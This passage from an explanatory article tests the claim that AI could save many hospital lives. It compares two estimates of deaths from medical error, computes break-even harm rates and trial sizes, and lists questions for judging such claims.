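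Researchers often don't look for harm systematically either. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, an October 2026 review, found that only two of its 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events. A planned four-hospital trial of AI that predicts cardiac arrests does include such monitoring. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, states that the risk should be minimal because the AI adds to usual care without altering it. But an alarm can save lives only by changing what staff do, and answering a false alarm leaves them less time for other patients.

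In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured benefit and new risk in the same visits. They had physicians review 1,469 visits in which Kenyan clinicians used an early version of AI Consult. In 118 visits, the AI's advice removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the clinician adopted at least part of the harmful advice. If all these risks were equally serious, the net gain would be 51 visits (118 − 67), less than half of the 118. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice, so these figures can't be used to estimate a death rate.

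### The same AI with two baselines

With the higher toll, AI would prevent about 50,300 deaths (251,454 × 0.4 × 0.5) and cause about 7,100 (35.4 million / 5,000). The net saving would be about 43,200 lives, roughly a third of the 125,000 originally claimed.

With the lower toll, AI would prevent only about 4,430 deaths and still cause about 7,100. The net result is about 2,650 lives lost.

The AI is the same in both calculations. Under these assumptions, it breaks even when error kills about 35,400 hospital patients a year, or 0.1% of those admitted. Kobewka and colleagues cite published estimates from 0.1% to 0.7% of admissions. The break-even point is at the bottom of that range, and the Yale figure of 0.06% is below it. If the Yale reviewers missed many deaths from misdiagnosis and the true toll is about 104,000, the AI would save about 13,700 lives on balance.

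Counting lives may also overstate the AI's benefit. By the Yale estimates, only about a third of preventable deaths occur in patients expected to live more than three months. If the AI prevented a representative mix of these deaths, about 1,430 of the 4,430 patients it saved would be expected to live that long. The people it killed could include healthier patients who had decades left to live.

### The harm rate at which the benefit vanishes

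An advocate who doesn't know how often AI kills patients can still calculate how often it would have to do so to cancel the benefit:

break-even harm rate = deaths from error × share AI could address × reduction achieved / patients exposed

The rate is about 1 in 700 with 251,454 deaths and about 1 in 8,000 with 22,165. The next question is whether anyone has shown that the AI is safer than that.

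*Counting the Bandages (2026)* applies the same method to office work. On one task, consultants using GPT-4 finished 11.5 minutes sooner but gave a wrong answer 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI was therefore worth using only if catching and fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

The Kenyan trial roughly rules out one of the two medical break-even rates, 1 in 700. Reviewers attributed no deaths to the AI among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. To rule out the other rate, 1 in 8,000, researchers would need about 24,000 patients and no deaths caused by AI. Even then, the result would depend on reviewers recognising such deaths, and patients at a Nairobi clinic are much less ill than those in an American hospital.

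Comparing total deaths avoids that judgement, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns that randomised trials cannot detect differences in rare harms. About 2% of US hospital patients die in hospital. The table uses the sample-size formula for trials to show the scale of the problem, assuming that researchers randomise each patient separately and want a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

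| Effect across 35.4 million admissions | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 125,000 lives saved | about 33,000 |
| 43,200 lives saved | about 280,000 |
| 2,650 lives lost | over 70 million |

If AI saved 125,000 lives a year, a trial smaller than the Swedish mammography trial could probably show it. But no practical trial could detect a net loss of 2,650 lives by counting all deaths, so ruling out such a loss would also require investigating individual deaths.

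### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were. A plus sign means lives saved and a minus sign means lives lost.

| Assumption changed | Net with 251,454 deaths | Net with 22,165 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | +43,200 | −2,650 |
| AI could address 20% of the deaths | +18,100 | −4,900 |
| AI could address 80% | +93,500 | +1,800 |
| AI prevents 15% of the deaths it addresses | +8,000 | −5,800 |
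| One new death per 10,000 patients | +46,700 | +900 |
| One new death per 2,500 | +36,100 | −9,700 |
| One new death per 1,000 | +14,900 | −31,000 |

The baseline determines which other assumption matters most. With the higher toll, halving or doubling the share AI could address changes the result far more than doing the same to the new-harm rate. With the lower toll, the new-harm rate matters more, and it has the least evidence of any term.

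Better AI can increase the benefit only up to a limit. In The Fulcrum, Pearl expects AI to become 8 to 16 times more clinically capable within three years. But even a system that prevented all 22,165 deaths would cause more deaths than it prevented if it killed more than one patient in 1,600.

Using the AI on fewer patients could save more lives. Suppose hospitals could identify the 10% of admissions that contain half of the deaths AI could address. With the lower toll, using it only for those patients would prevent about 2,200 deaths and cause about 700, a net saving of about 1,500 lives, compared with a net loss of 2,650 when it is used for all patients.

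Other safety measures could prevent some of the same deaths. *We could cut 180,000 preventable hospital deaths a year* (Kiani, 2026) points to safety protocols that have existed for decades. If those protocols prevented 180,000 of the 251,454 deaths, the same AI would save a net of about 7,200 lives instead of 43,200.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Suppose a regulator believes the death toll from human error is 251,454 a year when it is really 22,165. She approves the AI expecting it to save 43,200 lives a year, but it results in 2,650 additional deaths a year. If she believes the lower toll when the higher one is correct, she rejects a system that would have saved 43,200 lives a year.

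The case for approval depends on the assumed rate of new harm. At the rate used above, wrongly rejecting the AI would lead to 16 times as many deaths as wrongly approving it. An advocate could fairly argue that, if those were the only two possible tolls, even a 6% chance that the higher one was right would make approval the better bet. At one new death per 1,000 patients, however, wrongly approving the AI would cause 31,000 deaths, while wrongly rejecting it would fail to prevent 14,900. The higher toll would then have to be at least 68% likely to justify approval.

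The regulator could also release the AI in stages and require the company to investigate every death, which would narrow the range for new harm while researchers still dispute the baseline.

### Questions to ask about a claim

1. **Who judged that better care would have prevented these deaths?** Be wary if the source is another article repeating the number, or if the original study never assessed preventability.
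2. **Which of the deaths could this system have prevented?** An advocate who applies the benefits of "AI" to the entire toll has not answered.
3. **What shows that it would prevent them?** Test scores and better notes are not enough, because neither is a count of patients harmed.
4. **What would happen without the AI?** The answer is poor if it assumes that hospitals would make no other improvements, or compares the AI with clinicians who lack their usual tools.
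5. **How many patients would be exposed?** Counting only those who would otherwise have suffered an error leaves out most of the people the AI could harm.
6. **How many patients has the AI harmed, out of how many, and who checked?** "No incidents reported" is a bad answer unless someone was looking for them.
7. **What rate of new harm would cancel the benefit, and has anyone ruled it out?** If the break-even rate is 1 in 8,000, a study of 1,000 patients cannot do so, even if none of them died.
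8. **Does the conclusion hold with the lowest credible baseline?** A single total with no range suggests that nobody has checked.

An advocate could replace the original claim with one that the evidence supports:

Reviews of hospital deaths suggest that better care could prevent about 22,000 a year in the United States, though the true number may be several times higher. If an AI system could address 40% of those 22,000 deaths and prevented half of that 40%, it would avert about 4,400 a year. Using it for every hospital patient would save lives on balance only if it killed fewer than about one in 8,000 of them, and nobody has yet shown that its death rate would be that low.
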